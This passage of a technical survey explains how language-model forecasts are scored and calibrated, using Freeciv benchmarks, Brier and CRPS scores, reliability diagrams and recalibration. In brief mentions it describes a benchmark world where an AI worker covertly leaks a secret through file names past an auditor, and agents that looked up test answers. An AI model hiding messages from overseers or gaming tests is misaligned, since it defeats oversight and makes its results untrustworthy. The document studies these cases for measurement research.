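Suppose a second model gives the same quantiles for the Komi except that its p90 is 5,000 instead of 800. Both models give a 50% chance of more than 520 gold, so both get a Brier score of 0.25 on a yes-or-no question at that threshold. If the treasury ends at 200, however, the approximate CRPS is 176 for the first model and 344 for the second. The whole difference comes from the p90, which doesn't affect the Brier score at 520.

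Merrill and colleagues found that Brier scores and CRPS can rank models in opposite order. They recommend that forecasting tests use CRPS, the logarithmic score, or Brier scores at several thresholds in the upper tail. But the thresholds have to be high enough. In their measles data, Brier scores at nine thresholds from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes did not reveal the problem, presumably because much of the error lay at higher values.

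*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* criticises CRPS for favouring outcomes near the middle of a forecast, however little probability the forecast gave them. Suppose a forecast gives equal probability to a war that leaves the Komi with 100 to 300 gold and a peace that leaves them with 700 to 900, with the probability spread evenly within each range. If they end up with 800 gold, the CRPS is about 158. If they end up with 500, which the forecast ruled out, the CRPS is about 133, which is better because lower scores are better. An honest forecast still has the best expected score, but a good CRPS on one question doesn't show that the forecast gave the actual outcome a high probability.

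The logarithmic score would give an infinite penalty for the outcome of 500. But it is hard to use with five quantiles, because it depends on exactly how much probability the forecast gives to the amount that occurs. The way researchers filled in the tail makes the straight-line curve for the Komi end at about 907 gold, so a treasury of 1,000 would also receive an infinite penalty.

### Baselines and skill scores

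A CRPS of 60 gold or a Brier score of 0.22 is hard to interpret without a simple method's score for comparison. On yes-or-no questions, one such baseline is to answer 50% every time, which always gives a Brier score of 0.25. Another is to answer with the base rate every time. If 30% of civilizations lose a city, answering 30% for each one gives an average Brier score of 0.21.

The base rate is usually harder to beat than "always 50%", especially when events are rare. For events that happen 10% of the time, always forecasting 10% scores 0.09, so a model that scores 0.15 would comfortably beat "always 50%" but do worse than a forecast based on a simple count of past cases. If researchers calculate the rate from the questions they are scoring, the baseline also uses information that a real forecaster would lack. Li and colleagues calculate it that way, but they also give their models the rate.

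For numerical questions, the usual baselines are the last observed value and a fitted trend. A skill score expresses the improvement as a share of the baseline's error:

skill = 1 − (model's average score / baseline's average score)

A score of zero means no improvement over the baseline, 1 means a perfect forecast, and a negative score means the baseline did better. The table compares the Komi forecast, which has a CRPS of about 60, with three baselines for an outcome of 540.

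| Baseline | Its forecast | Its error | Skill of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last observed value | 261 | 279 | 0.78 |
| Trend from turn 40 to turn 60 | 426 | 114 | 0.47 |
| Trend over the last five turns | 507 | 33 | −0.82 |

The same forecast can look excellent or poor depending on the baseline, and the short trend may have come so close by luck. A skill score is informative only when averaged over many questions, using a baseline the researchers chose before seeing the outcomes. Single-number baselines are also fairly easy to beat on average, because a model can improve on the same central guess by adding a sensible range.

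Li and colleagues use a trend through the two most recent snapshots. They add up the errors for each group of related quantities in a world before dividing, so that one question on which the trend was almost exact can't produce an enormous negative score. They also limit each result to between −1 and 1. A missing numerical answer counts as twice the trend's error, so a model cannot gain by skipping hard questions.

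A model's forecasts can contain useful information even if they score no better than always answering 50%. A forecaster that picks the right answer 70% of the time but always claims to be 90% sure has a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as always answering 50%. If it had claimed 70%, it would have scored 0.21, which is better. Splitting the Brier score into parts, one of which measures calibration, can distinguish the overconfident forecaster from one with no information.

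If the model scores worse than the other baselines, its reading of the case, or its confidence in that reading, made its forecasts worse. If it scores worse than the last observed value or a trend, a user would have done better with simple arithmetic on the report's tables.

Small gains over a baseline may still be worthwhile. Li and colleagues estimate from their replays that even a forecaster who knew the complete saved game could improve on the base rates' Brier score by only about 0.11. A model that improves on it by 0.02 has therefore achieved nearly a fifth of the possible improvement.

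Some baselines contain more information than they seem to. In the human pilot of FBSim, Lee and colleagues compared ten people with a forecast that gave each of the five bins the same probability. That even forecast scored 0.152, while the individuals averaged 0.171 and their combined forecast scored 0.154. The even forecast benefited from the bins, which covered only the range the researchers thought plausible. The pilot had just 24 questions about two worlds, so it is weak evidence about how well people forecast.

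### Combining gold, cities and technologies

CRPS has the same units as the quantity being forecast, so treasury scores, which are in gold, would almost entirely determine an average of raw scores. To put the scores on a common scale, Lee and colleagues divide each one by a fixed range: 40 for cities, 60 for technologies and 2,000 for the treasury. The Komi forecast's score of 60 gold becomes 0.03.

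These ranges determine how much each kind of error counts. An error of one city adds as much to the average as an error of 1.5 technologies or 50 gold. If the treasury's range were halved to 1,000, every error in gold would count twice as much, and a model that forecast cities well but gold poorly could rank lower with the same forecasts. Lee and colleagues took the ranges from the bins in their human pilot to keep people and models on the same scale. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show that 50 gold matters as much as a city.

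A fixed range also does not cap the score. A forecast spread evenly over the whole range would score at most 0.33 if the outcome fell inside it. The nine selected models averaged 0.64 on questions about turn 270, so either many outcomes fell outside the ranges or the models did far worse than evenly spread forecasts would have.

Li and colleagues instead take logarithms of treasuries and populations, so errors are measured as ratios. A forecast that is wrong by a factor of two then gets about the same penalty for a rich civilization as for a poor one. Taking logarithms also reduces the penalty for extreme forecasts. If the outcome is 200 gold, a p90 of 5,000 is penalized eight times as much as a p90 of 800 when errors are measured in gold, but only 2.3 times as much when they are measured in logarithms. Someone planning hospital beds for an epidemic would care about the absolute number of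 cases, so for them the logarithmic scale could understate the most harmful mistakes.

### One outcome or many rollouts

All the scores above compare a forecast with a single outcome, so luck can decide which forecaster wins. If the true chance of war is 60%, a forecaster who says 60% has an expected Brier score 0.09 lower (better) than one who says 90%. But if war breaks out, the first scores 0.16 and the second 0.01. The worse forecaster therefore wins six times out of ten on a single question, and about one time in six over ten independent questions like it.

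With enough questions, this luck averages out. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) notes that researchers can estimate a Brier score from outcomes alone, and that the true probabilities have the lowest expected score. In the war example, the expected gap of 0.09 would be twice its standard error with about 43 independent questions. That many would be hard to get from a benchmark whose questions all come from 11 worlds.

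Lee and colleagues' proposal to score against many rollouts removes most of this luck from each question. If the event occurs in a share *f* of *N* rollouts, the expected score becomes:

expected value of (*q* − *f*)² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*

| Rollouts | Expected score for stating 60% | Expected score for stating 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.240 | 0.330 |
| 8 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.092 |
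| Exact probability known | 0 | 0.090 |

The expected gap between the forecasters is still 0.09, but with 100 rollouts the worse forecaster would win by luck less than one time in a thousand. The scores are also easier to interpret, because zero now means a perfect forecast even when the event's probability is near 50%. The same approach works for numerical questions if researchers compare the forecast probability of ending at or below each amount with the share of rollouts that do.

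More rollouts of the same games don't add new worlds, however, so they can't show how a model would do on different ones. They also measure the chance of an event given everything in the saved file, but the forecaster sees only the report. Suppose two games produce identical reports, but a hidden difference in temperament makes the chance of war 30% in one and 90% in the other. The best possible forecast for both is 60%, which still has a squared error of 0.09 against the actual chance in each game.

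*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) has since scored language models against known probabilities in three artificial worlds simpler than Freeciv. In each, the researchers can calculate the exact chance of an outcome given only what the model reads. In one world, an AI worker leaks a secret letter half the time by hiding it at a set position in a file name. The auditor knows only that the secret is one of, say, eight letters. When the worker isn't leaking, one of those eight letters still appears at that position by chance 8 times in 26. If the auditor sees one of the eight there, the probability of a leak is therefore 1/(1 + 8/26), or 76.5%.

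Dai and colleagues score 16 models by how much their expected logarithmic score exceeds the lowest achievable one. For a forecast of 90% when the true probability is 60%, this excess is 0.31, the difference between the 0.98 and 0.67 given earlier. Another advantage of the method appeared when they gave some AI agents access to the test answers. These agents could get every answer right, often by looking it up, but when Dai and colleagues scored the same answers against the true probabilities, the agents' average accuracy was below the best achievable from the text alone.

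Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to the proposal in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, because they run a simulator repeatedly from the same situation. A robot arm pushes a cube past an object it must not touch. The result depends on friction, delay and a small position error, none of which the model sees. They run all 80 combinations of these, so the frequencies are exact for that simulator. Their model's stated chance of an accident was off by an average of 2.4 percentage points on unfamiliar layouts.

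They then trained the model further on judgments of which of two outcomes was closer to what happened. This training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability to outcomes that occurred in none of the 80 runs. They could not have seen this directly with a single run per layout, because an outcome missing from one run may just be uncommon.

Other projects run repeated simulations but use them for other purposes. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models*, restart simulated conversations 50 times from the same point and train a model to predict how often each kind of reply occurs. They judge the model mainly by how well an agent performs with its advice. Li and colleagues also have replays but score the models against one outcome.

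Applying the proposal to Freeciv would therefore be new compared with these studies. However, Li and colleagues found that reloading a saved game makes the computer players reconsider their form of government, which changes how often governments fall afterwards, so frequencies from reloaded games can differ slightly from the chances in an uninterrupted game. Researchers could avoid this mismatch by defining the question as what happens after a reload.

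## Measuring calibration

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions about Freeciv games. It assigns 80% to 50 of the events, and 30 of them happen. It assigns 20% to the other 50, and 10 happen. Its average Brier score is 0.22, slightly better than the 0.24 it would have earned by giving the base rate of 40% every time. That score doesn't show whether the model stated the wrong probabilities or just had little information.

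A reliability table separates the two by grouping forecasts with the same stated probability and comparing each group with its outcomes.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Actual frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 10 | 20% | None |
| 80% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 20 points too high |

The reliability diagram below plots the same figures. The dots mark the diagonal where all of a perfectly calibrated forecaster's groups would lie. B is the 20% group and A is the 80% group.

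```
Actual frequency
100% |                               .
 80% |                         .
 60% |                   .     A
 40% |             .
 20% |       B
  0% | .
     +----------------------------------
       0%    20%   40%   60%   80%   100%
              Stated probability
```

Point A lies below the diagonal because the model gave these events probabilities that were too high. An overconfident forecaster's points typically lie below the diagonal on the right and above it on the left, because the stated probabilities are more extreme than the observed frequencies.

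A group can also miss the diagonal by luck. If each of the 50 events had an 80% chance, between 34 and 45 would happen in about 97% of such groups, and 30 or fewer in about 0.1%. The gap at A is therefore too large to attribute to chance, provided the events are independent. A good diagram shows this range as a vertical bar at each point of the diagonal, so that readers don't mistake noise for miscalibration.

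### Splitting the Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to divide the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and its actual frequency. Despite the name, a lower value is better.
- Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's frequency and the overall base rate. It measures discrimination, and a higher value is better.
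- Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate. It depends only on the events.

In the example, half the forecasts are in each group and the base rate is 0.4:

- reliability = ½ × (0.8 − 0.6)² + ½ × (0.2 − 0.2)² = 0.02
- resolution = ½ × (0.6 − 0.4)² + ½ × (0.2 − 0.4)² = 0.04
- uncertainty = 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24

The total is 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22. Someone who knows this record can read every "80%" as 60%, which removes the reliability penalty and lowers the score to 0.20. The resolution stays at 0.04 because the events are still in the same two groups.

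The split also distinguishes the two forecasters who both scored 0.25 in the discussion of baselines. If half of all events happen, the forecaster who always answers 50% has reliability and resolution terms of zero. The one who claims 90% certainty and is right 70% of the time has 0.04 for each term, and these cancel in the score.

The three parts add up exactly only if all forecasts in a group have the same value. When researchers group everything from 70% to 80% together, they ignore differences within the group, so the sum can be slightly off.

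### Expected calibration error

Machine-learning papers more often report the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers divide the scale from 0 to 1 into bins, often ten, and find the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that happened. They then average the absolute gaps, weighting each bin by its number of forecasts. In the example, the ECE is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0 = 0.10, so the stated probabilities were off by ten percentage points on average.

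Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how the forecasts are binned. For example, a model might forecast 60% on 50 questions and 80% on another 50, with 35 events happening in each group. With a separate bin for each group, the forecasts in each bin differ from the observed frequency by ten percentage points, so the ECE is 0.10. With a single bin from 50% to 100%, the average forecast and the observed frequency are both 70%, so the ECE is zero.

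Small samples inflate the ECE, even for a perfect forecaster. Suppose 20 events each have a 50% chance and the forecaster correctly gives 50% for all of them. The chance that exactly ten happen is less than a fifth, and the gap between the forecast and the observed frequency averages 0.09. Adding more bins like this one does not lower the average, because the ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. With 200 forecasts per bin, the average gap falls to 0.03. It is also smaller for more extreme probabilities. For 20 events that each have a 10% chance, correct forecasts give an average gap of only about 0.05. A model with an ECE of 0.09 on a few hundred questions may therefore be perfectly calibrated, and comparing models tested on different numbers of questions can be misleading.

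A good remedy is to estimate what a calibrated forecaster would have scored. Researchers keep the model's forecasts, draw random outcomes as if every stated probability were correct, compute the ECE, and repeat this a thousand times. For the 100 forecasts above, the simulated ECE averages about 0.045, so ordinary noise could account for less than half of the observed 0.10.

The reliability term has a similar bias, which is easier to remove. In a group of *n* forecasts with actual frequency *f*, chance adds about *f*(1 − *f*)/(*n* − 1) to the squared gap. Subtracting this from the squared gap in both groups lowers the reliability term from 0.020 to about 0.016.

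Other methods avoid choosing bins by hand. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* recommends a procedure that assumes only that events with higher stated probabilities happen at least as often. If 12 of 20 events at 60% happen but only 9 of 20 at 70%, the procedure pools the two groups and gives both a frequency of 52.5%. It repeats this until the frequencies never fall as the stated probability rises, so the data determine the groups. Smooth ECE, a measure by Błasiok and Nakkiran, instead takes weighted averages over neighbouring forecasts. Moving a forecast from 49.9% to 50.1% then barely changes the score, whereas with bins it could put the forecast in a different group. Neither method eliminates noise, so the comparison with simulated outcomes is still useful.

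### Coverage of quantile forecasts

The simplest check for numerical forecasts is coverage. If a model gives a p10 and a p90 for each of many treasuries, about 80% of the outcomes should fall between them, 10% below and 10% above.

A model's forecasts can have a serious fault that coverage of the middle range alone doesn't reveal. The table shows invented results for 100 treasuries, each from a separate game, grouped by where the outcome fell among a model's five quantiles.

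| Where the treasury ended | Calibrated | Ranges too narrow | Ranges too wide | Forecasts too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below p10 | 10 | 22 | 3 | 17 |
| p10 to p25 | 15 | 14 | 10 | 24 |
| p25 to p50 | 25 | 15 | 36 | 28 |
| p50 to p75 | 25 | 14 | 35 | 18 |
| p75 to p90 | 15 | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| Above p90 | 10 | 22 | 4 | 3 |
| Between p10 and p90 | 80 | 56 | 93 | 80 |

The model in the last column has exactly the right coverage between p10 and p90, even though its forecasts are too high. Treasuries fell below its p10 nearly six times as often as they rose above its p90. Researchers should therefore report separately how often outcomes fall below p10 and how often they rise above p90. Separate rates matter for FBSim, where Lee and colleagues mention a model whose p10 was above about half of the treasuries at the longest horizons.

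Researchers can plot a histogram of where each outcome fell in its forecast distribution. If the model's five quantiles for the Komi's gold are 150, 340, 520, 640 and 800, and they end with 540, the outcome is at about the 54% point. For a calibrated forecaster, these positions are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so the bars are level. Ranges that are too narrow produce tall bars at both ends, ranges that are too wide produce a hump in the middle, and forecasts that are too high make the bars slope down from left to right. The intervals between these five quantiles cover unequal shares of the probability, so researchers need to divide each count by the expected count before drawing the bars.

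A level histogram is necessary for calibration but doesn't prove it. If a model's forecasts are too high in peaceful games, as in the last column, and too low by the same amount in games with wars, the two slopes nearly cancel in the combined histogram. Separate histograms for the two kinds of game would reveal the problem. Treasuries are also difficult to place in a histogram because many end at exactly zero. If a model's p10 is 0 gold, no treasury can fall below it, even if 30% are empty. Researchers have to decide beforehand how to count such ties, for example by placing each one at a random point in the range of percentiles that the forecast assigns to zero.

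### Ranges from eleven models

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured the coverage of language models' forecasts on 1,000 numerical questions generated from news articles, such as how large the shortfall in silver supply would be in 2025. The models could search a fixed collection of about 320,000 articles before giving a range meant to have a 90% chance of containing the answer.

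None of the eleven models reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, then Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%, while DeepSeek v3.2 was lowest at 61.5%. With 1,000 independent questions, the standard error of such a figure is about 1.3 percentage points. The best model's 11-point shortfall is therefore clear, but the one-point difference between Grok 4 and GPT-5.4 could be due to chance.

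The models widened their ranges on questions where their estimates were worse, but not by enough. Most models' ranges contained more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of answers above 100,000. When the prompt asked for a range without stating a confidence level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2%. In a version of the test with background information but no search, three models gave 80%, 90% and 95% ranges. The coverage of all three fell short at every level, and by more at the higher ones.

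Any model could reach 90% coverage by giving very wide ranges, so Qin and Andriushchenko also use a proper interval score. For a 90% range from *l* to *u*, the score is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the answer falls outside the range. They compute it on the logarithms of the values so that errors count as ratios.

| Range | Score if the answer is 150 | Score if the answer is 400 |
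|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | 0.69 | 14.56 |
| 50 to 500 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

A lower interval score is better. A narrow range scores better than a wide one if it contains the answer, but much worse if it doesn't. The interval score showed differences that weren't visible in coverage. GPT-5.1 covered slightly fewer answers than GPT-5.4 but had a clearly better interval score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered 68.0% of answers and had a relatively poor interval score, so its ranges were wide and still often missed the answer.

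Some of the questions seem to test knowledge more than forecasting. Qin and Andriushchenko give three examples, and two of them concern facts that were public before the forecasting period began in September 2025: the $300 billion a year in climate finance that countries agreed on in 2024, and the death toll of the Air India crash in June 2025. A model that gets these wrong may have failed to find a figure, or may have counted differently from the article. The results are good evidence that these models' ranges were too narrow, but weaker evidence about how the models judge uncertain future events.

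### How many independent tests there are

The calculations above treat each question as a separate test. FBSim's 4,655 yes-or-no questions come from only 11 worlds, about 423 from each, and a single lost war can decide dozens of them. The usual correction for data in clusters depends on *ρ*, the correlation between the results of two questions from the same world. With *m* questions per world:

equivalent number of independent questions = total questions / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

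If *ρ* is 0.05, the divisor is 1 + 422 × 0.05 = 22.1, and the 4,655 questions carry about as much information as 210 independent ones. The 0.05 is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on *ρ*.

| Correlation within a world | Equivalent independent questions | 95% margin on a frequency near 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,655 | ±1.4 points |
| 0.01 | 892 | ±3.3 points |
| 0.05 | 210 | ±6.8 points |
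| 0.20 | 55 | ±13.3 points |

Even a correlation too small to notice in a plot, among questions about the same world, makes the margin of error several times wider. Writing more questions about the same worlds barely helps, because with a correlation of 0.05, 11 worlds can never provide more information than 11/0.05 = 220 independent questions. Adding another 11 worlds would double the information.

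The same mistake is common in tests of AI agents that operate phones and computers. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, point out that tasks within one app share menus and navigation, so an agent that fails one is likely to fail others. They found that confidence intervals calculated as if every attempt were an independent coin flip greatly understate the uncertainty.

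The remedy for FBSim is to resample whole worlds, a method called the cluster bootstrap. Researchers draw 11 worlds at random from the 11 they have, allowing repeats, and keep every question from each world they draw. They compute the score or the reliability diagram for this set, repeat the process a few thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the results as the margin of error. If the result depends heavily on one world with an unusual war, some sets will contain that world three times and others not at all, so the margin will be wide.

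To compare two models, researchers should score both on the same worlds and resample the per-world differences between their scores. Difficulty that affects both models then largely cancels out, so the margin of error on the difference is usually narrower than the margins of the separate scores would suggest.

D'Oro and colleagues resample the tasks within each app but keep the set of apps fixed, because they chose the apps deliberately and want to know how agents perform on them. The 11 Freeciv worlds are random draws from a generator and matter only as a sample of the worlds it can produce, so the worlds themselves need resampling.

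Resampling can't fully make up for having only 11 worlds. A typical resample contains only about seven different worlds, and the resulting margins of error tend to be somewhat too narrow. A simple alternative is to compute one score per world and treat the 11 scores as the data, with the wider margins of error used for small samples.

Li and colleagues' Freeciv benchmark has many more worlds, 475 in total. They average the numerical scores within each world before averaging across worlds. They tested the two expensive models in their study, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on a reduced set of 190 saved moments, each from a different world. That set may well be more informative than thousands of questions about 11 worlds.

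### Tests with known probabilities

All these methods have to estimate the true frequencies from outcomes. ProbabilityBench avoids this because its probabilities are known exactly. Dai and colleagues built two worlds besides the one with the leaking AI worker. In one, a model forecasts whether a journal or conference will accept a paper, and in the other, it forecasts whether a company will default on its debts.

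In the peer-review world, eight qualities such as novelty and clarity determine a paper's score. The program adds a random adjustment that the model never sees, which is zero 72% of the time, positive 14% and negative 14%. A paper without a serious flaw is accepted if the total reaches 11.5. All adjustments are whole numbers, so a paper with a score of 12 is accepted unless the adjustment is negative, and its true chance of acceptance is 86%. A paper with a score of 11 needs a positive adjustment, so its chance is 14%.

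The model reads a short memo that describes the paper but may omit some of its qualities. If the memo omits novelty, and papers that fit the rest of the description are equally likely to score 11 or 12, the correct forecast is the average of the chances for those two scores, 50%. Dai and colleagues calculate the correct forecast for every memo this way, averaging over all the hidden possibilities. The memo also includes irrelevant details, such as the month of submission, and leaves out the rules. Models have to work out what matters from general knowledge and examples of other memos with their outcomes.

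With 25 such examples, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the true probabilities in the peer-review world, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest in the other two. In a separate test on peer review, Dai and colleagues compared GPT-5.6 Luna with Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that returns probabilities for a list of answers instead of generating text. As the number of examples rose from 0 to 50, Jev's excess logarithmic score improved from 0.248 to 0.203, while Luna's worsened from 0.199 to 0.411.

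About 24% of papers in this world are accepted. A forecaster who ignored the memos and gave every paper this base rate would be perfectly calibrated, and its excess would be about 0.36, based on the figures that Dai and colleagues publish. Luna did worse than this forecaster when given 50 examples, though it had done much better without any. It may have overfitted to chance patterns in the 50 outcomes.

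The excess score is also a stricter test than calibration. A small excess guarantees good calibration. If the excess is 0.02, for example, the error in any bin's average forecast, multiplied by the bin's share of all questions, is at most 0.10. But a forecaster can be well calibrated and still have a large excess, as the base-rate forecaster shows.

Known probabilities also let researchers test the calibration measures themselves. Dai and colleagues scored the true probabilities as if they were a model's forecasts, using a measure that takes the largest weighted gap across ten bins and dozens of groups of papers or companies. The correct result is zero, but the estimate was positive at every sample size they tried, approaching zero as the sample grew. This upward bias has the same cause as the ECE's, though searching for the largest gap makes this measure especially sensitive to noise.

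### A correction tested on new market scenarios

*Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (Dixon, 2026) tests whether a correction learned on some cases works on others. The test uses 520 generated scenarios about a financial market that may be favourable, weakening or severely stressed. Each scenario gives starting probabilities for the three states and evidence about earnings, credit, funding, economic activity and volatility. An invented probability model links the evidence to the states, so the correct probabilities for the states are known exactly.

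In one scenario, the starting probabilities were 50%, 30% and 20%. All the evidence was good except for elevated volatility, and the correct probability of a favourable market was 99.3%. GPT-4.1-mini gave it 35% and put the other 65% on a weakening market. The prompt's definition of a weakening market mentioned elevated volatility, so the model may have given too much weight to that match.

These percentages are the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A, B and C as its next token, not numbers it wrote out. Dixon corrected them with a formula that converts the three probabilities to logarithms of their ratios, adjusts these linearly, and converts them back. Dixon fitted the formula on 240 scenarios, used 80 more to choose between versions and a further 100 to set margins of error, and kept the last 100 for the final test. The error in the table is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,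 which is zero when two sets of probabilities match.

| Result on the 100 test scenarios | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Error before correction | 0.190 | 0.151 |
| Error after correction | 0.039 | 0.037 |
| Reduction in error | 79.5% | 75.8% |
| Most likely state identified, before | 65.2% | 72.0% |
| Most likely state identified, after | 80.8% | 79.8% |

A companion paper, *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026), describes the same experiment in more detail. Before the correction, a model's apparent uncertainty about a scenario had a correlation of about zero with the uncertainty of the correct answer. After the correction, the correlation was 0.74. The raw probabilities therefore contained information about the answer, but it was unusable without correction.

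The margins of error came from split conformal prediction. Dixon measured the corrected forecasts' errors on the 100 scenarios set aside for this purpose and chose a margin large enough to contain about 90% of them. On the test scenarios, the same margin contained the correct probabilities 94 times out of 100 for one model and 90 times for the other. The method could also widen a model's treasury ranges, but its guarantee holds only if the new cases resemble the ones used to set the margin.

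Each model read every scenario five times, but the analysis resamples whole scenarios and doesn't count the repeats as new evidence. This is right because differences between repeats made up less than 2% of the squared error, so five readings of a scenario gave little more information than one.

Both models are old and small by current standards, and one invented market is a narrow test. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that a correction can carry over to new scenarios of the same kind.

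### What recalibration can and cannot repair

The simplest form of recalibration replaces the stated probability with the frequency at which similar forecasts have come true, as when "80%" becomes 60% in the first example. VOCAL does much the same for verbal expressions.

The correction needs enough past forecasts. If events forecast at 80% happen 60% of the time, leaving the forecasts uncorrected adds (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04 to their average Brier score. Replacing 80% with the frequency observed in *n* past outcomes adds 0.6 × 0.4/*n* on average, because that frequency is only an estimate. The two increases are equal at six outcomes, so with fewer than six the correction makes the score worse on average. With 50 outcomes, the correction adds only about 0.005. Researchers also need to test the correction on new questions, because replacing each group's probability with its observed frequency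 can never worsen the score on the questions used to calculate that frequency.

*Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, 2026) tests Jev on questions whose exact probabilities follow from numbers in the prompt. When Jev chose between "True" and "False", its probabilities were off by 23.6 percentage points on average. Adjusting them with a fitted curve reduced the average error to 12.0 points. Porcedda fitted the curve on the same questions used to measure the improvement, so this result is weaker evidence than Dixon's, although a curve with so few adjustable numbers can overfit only slightly.

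Recalibrating yes-or-no forecasts adds no discrimination. It can change 80% to 60%, but all 50 events in that group still get the same probability. Relabelling these two groups can't bring the score below 0.20. To do better, the forecaster has to distinguish between events within a group. If it split the 50 into 25 events that happen 80% of the time and 25 that happen 40% of the time, and gave those probabilities, the score would fall to 0.18.

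Recalibration can still change which answer looks more likely. If events given a 60% probability happen only 40% of the time, relabelling them as 40% changes the pick from yes to no, which is right more often. Dixon's correction also improved the choice of the most likely state. With three states, the formula can correct, for example, for a model's tendency to put too much probability on a weakening market and too little on a favourable one. It uses only the information in the model's three probabilities.

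A correction can also fail when new games differ from the ones used to fit it. Suppose events forecast at 80% happen 80% of the time in peaceful Freeciv games and 40% of the time in games with major wars, and a researcher fits the correction on an equal mix. The overall frequency is 60%, so the correction changes every 80% forecast to 60%. If the next games are all peaceful, the correction makes accurate forecasts worse. If they all have major wars, 60% is better than 80% but still 20 points too high. Fitting separate corrections for peaceful games and games with major wars would solve this only if the forecaster could tell from the report which kind it was facing.

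Changes to the prompt can cause the same problem. In the market experiment, rewording a scenario without changing its content left the probabilities within a preset margin in 94% of cases for one model and 100% for the other. Dixon reports that moving the evidence ahead of the definitions of the three states lowered those figures to 71% and 81%. Porcedda found that Jev's average error on the same questions fell from 23.6 points when it chose between "True" and "False" to 8.2 points when it gave the probability of a statement directly. A correction fitted to one of these answer formats would distort answers in the other.

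Researchers could use Li and colleagues' 475 Freeciv worlds to test directly how well a correction carries over to different games. Of these worlds, 225 share one set of rules and one difficulty level, while the other 250 vary the rules, the skill of the computer players, the size of the map and the number of civilizations. Researchers could fit a correction on the first group and apply it unchanged to the second. If the corrected forecasts scored worse there than the uncorrected ones, the correction would reflect something about the first group that isn't true of Freeciv in general.

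## Judging a written summary

The questions in FBSim come from fixed templates, so every model answers the same ones. When a model writes a paragraph about the Komi instead, it decides which claims to make, how precise to make them and which to hedge. It may leave out the treasury because gold is hard to predict. It may also write sentences that no outcome could refute, such as "the Komi will face new challenges".

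Unhedged claims are hard to score because a reader can't tell whether the model was certain or just didn't mention its doubts. Ulmer and colleagues describe a test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify news articles from short excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its responses, so the great majority of its wrong answers had no hedge.

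### Turning prose into forecasts

Researchers can convert a summary into forecasts they can score in six steps:

1. Split the text into separate claims. "The Komi will keep their cities and grow richer" contains two.
2. Write down an event, a date and a resolution rule for each claim before anyone looks at the outcome.
3. Read off the stated probability, or convert the label to a number using a scale fixed in advance. The scale also needs a number for claims with no hedge, such as 99%.
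4. Mark the claims that no outcome could settle, and leave them out of the score.
5. Score the remaining claims against the held-out outcomes.
6. Report the score together with the share of claims that were testable.

The rules for judging a summary have to be set before the outcome is known, because most sentences have more than one reasonable reading and someone who knows the result can pick whichever suits them. Suppose the model writes that the Komi will keep all their cities, and they then lose two of their 19 and found three new ones. They now have 20, so the claim is true if it means that the number of cities won't fall, but false if it means that they will keep the original 19.

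In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) used a similar procedure on biographies of 500 people. A language model split each biography into claims, removed the subjective ones, converted phrases like "I believe" into probabilities and checked the claims against Wikipedia. If a claim contains several hedges, averaging their values is reasonable, since Duan and colleagues cite evidence that readers do roughly the same.

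For longer texts, it also helps to record where each claim appears. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) tested long answers made up of units whose correct content was known in advance. It used the model's average token probability as its confidence, and the calibration error rose from about 0.2 near the start of an answer to more than 0.5 near the end, a difference that a single score for the whole text would have hidden.

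### A worked example

The following summary of the Komi's prospects is invented, as are the outcomes used to score it:

> Tensions around the Komi will grow. They will almost certainly know at least 10 technologies at turn 90. They will very likely still have all their cities. Their territory will very likely be no smaller than it is now. The treasury will probably exceed 400 gold.

Suppose the prompt defined "almost certainly" as 97%, "very likely" as 90% and "probably" as 70%. Only the second sentence gives a date, turn 90, so the researchers decide to apply it to the others too. They then run the game, and the Komi lose a war at turn 80.

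| Claim | Resolution rule at turn 90 | Stated chance | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensions will grow | None | None | Cannot be settled | Not scored |
| At least 10 technologies | The game counts 10 or more | 97% | 16 | 0.001 |
| All cities kept | The game counts 19 or more | 90% | 14 | 0.81 |
| Territory no smaller | At least the area held at turn 60 | 90% | Smaller | 0.81 |
| More than 400 gold | The treasury holds over 400 | 70% | 540 | 0.09 |

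Four of the five claims were testable. Their average score was 0.43, much worse than the 0.25 you would get by always answering 50%. But this average depends heavily on which claims the model included.

The researchers might have made the claim about tensions testable by interpreting it as "the Komi will be at war with a neighbour at turn 90", but the forecast would then have been partly theirs. It would be better to ask the model what it meant while the outcome is still hidden, and to count the claim as untestable if the answer is no more specific than the claim.

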